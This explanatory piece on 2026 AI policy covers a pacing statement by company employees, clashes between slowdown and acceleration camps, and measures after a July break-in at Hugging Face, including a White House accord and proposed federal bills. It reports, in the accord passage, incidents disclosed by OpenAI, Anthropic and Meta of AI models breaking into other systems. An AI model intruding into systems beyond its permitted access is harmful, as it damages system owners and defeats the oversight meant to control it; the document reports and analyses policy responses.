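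*Pacing the Frontier*, July's statement by AI company employees, attracted a similar mixture of supporters. By its own count, the number of signatories has risen from 1,171 to 1,386. Developing tools for pacing doesn't commit anyone to using them, and Ilya Sutskever, who once planned to build superintelligence without releasing any products, wrote in support that people should develop the tools before they need them.

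The positions conflict when a measure restricts what someone can do. Limits on capability growth would please supporters of a slowdown, but people who welcome superhuman AI would object that lives would be lost to the delay. Requiring approval before release would make staged release a legal requirement, but Kapoor and Narayanan would worry that defenders might wait longer for useful tools. Chip controls divide even the people who want AI to slow down, because the controls protect the American lead that Amodei wants to use but make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Lifland wants.

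### What changed after July

Several things happened after the break-in at Hugging Face:

- Anthropic gave outside evaluators access like that of employees, delayed training its next model and moved staff to safety work.
- Six companies signed the White House accord.
- Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could make confident decisions about safety.
- California sued OpenAI.

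Others remained proposals in early December:

- approval before release, under the MONITOR Act;
- limits on capability growth, under the SAFE AI Act;
- Amodei's plan for a federal law, which would include a speed limit on AI building its own successors.

The July incident influenced some of these decisions more clearly than others. Amodei gave it as a reason for slowing down in the September essay that committed Anthropic to outside evaluators. The lawsuit is about the attack itself. The accord's clause about models breaking into other systems came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents, so the July incident was probably only part of the reason for it. The connection to the federal bills is an inference from their timing and content.

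The state laws originated earlier. SB 53 and the RAISE Act date from 2025, and Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 315 in early 2026, though the governor didn't sign it until July. The government's order to withdraw Anthropic's models, its most forceful intervention of the year, came four weeks before the break-in.
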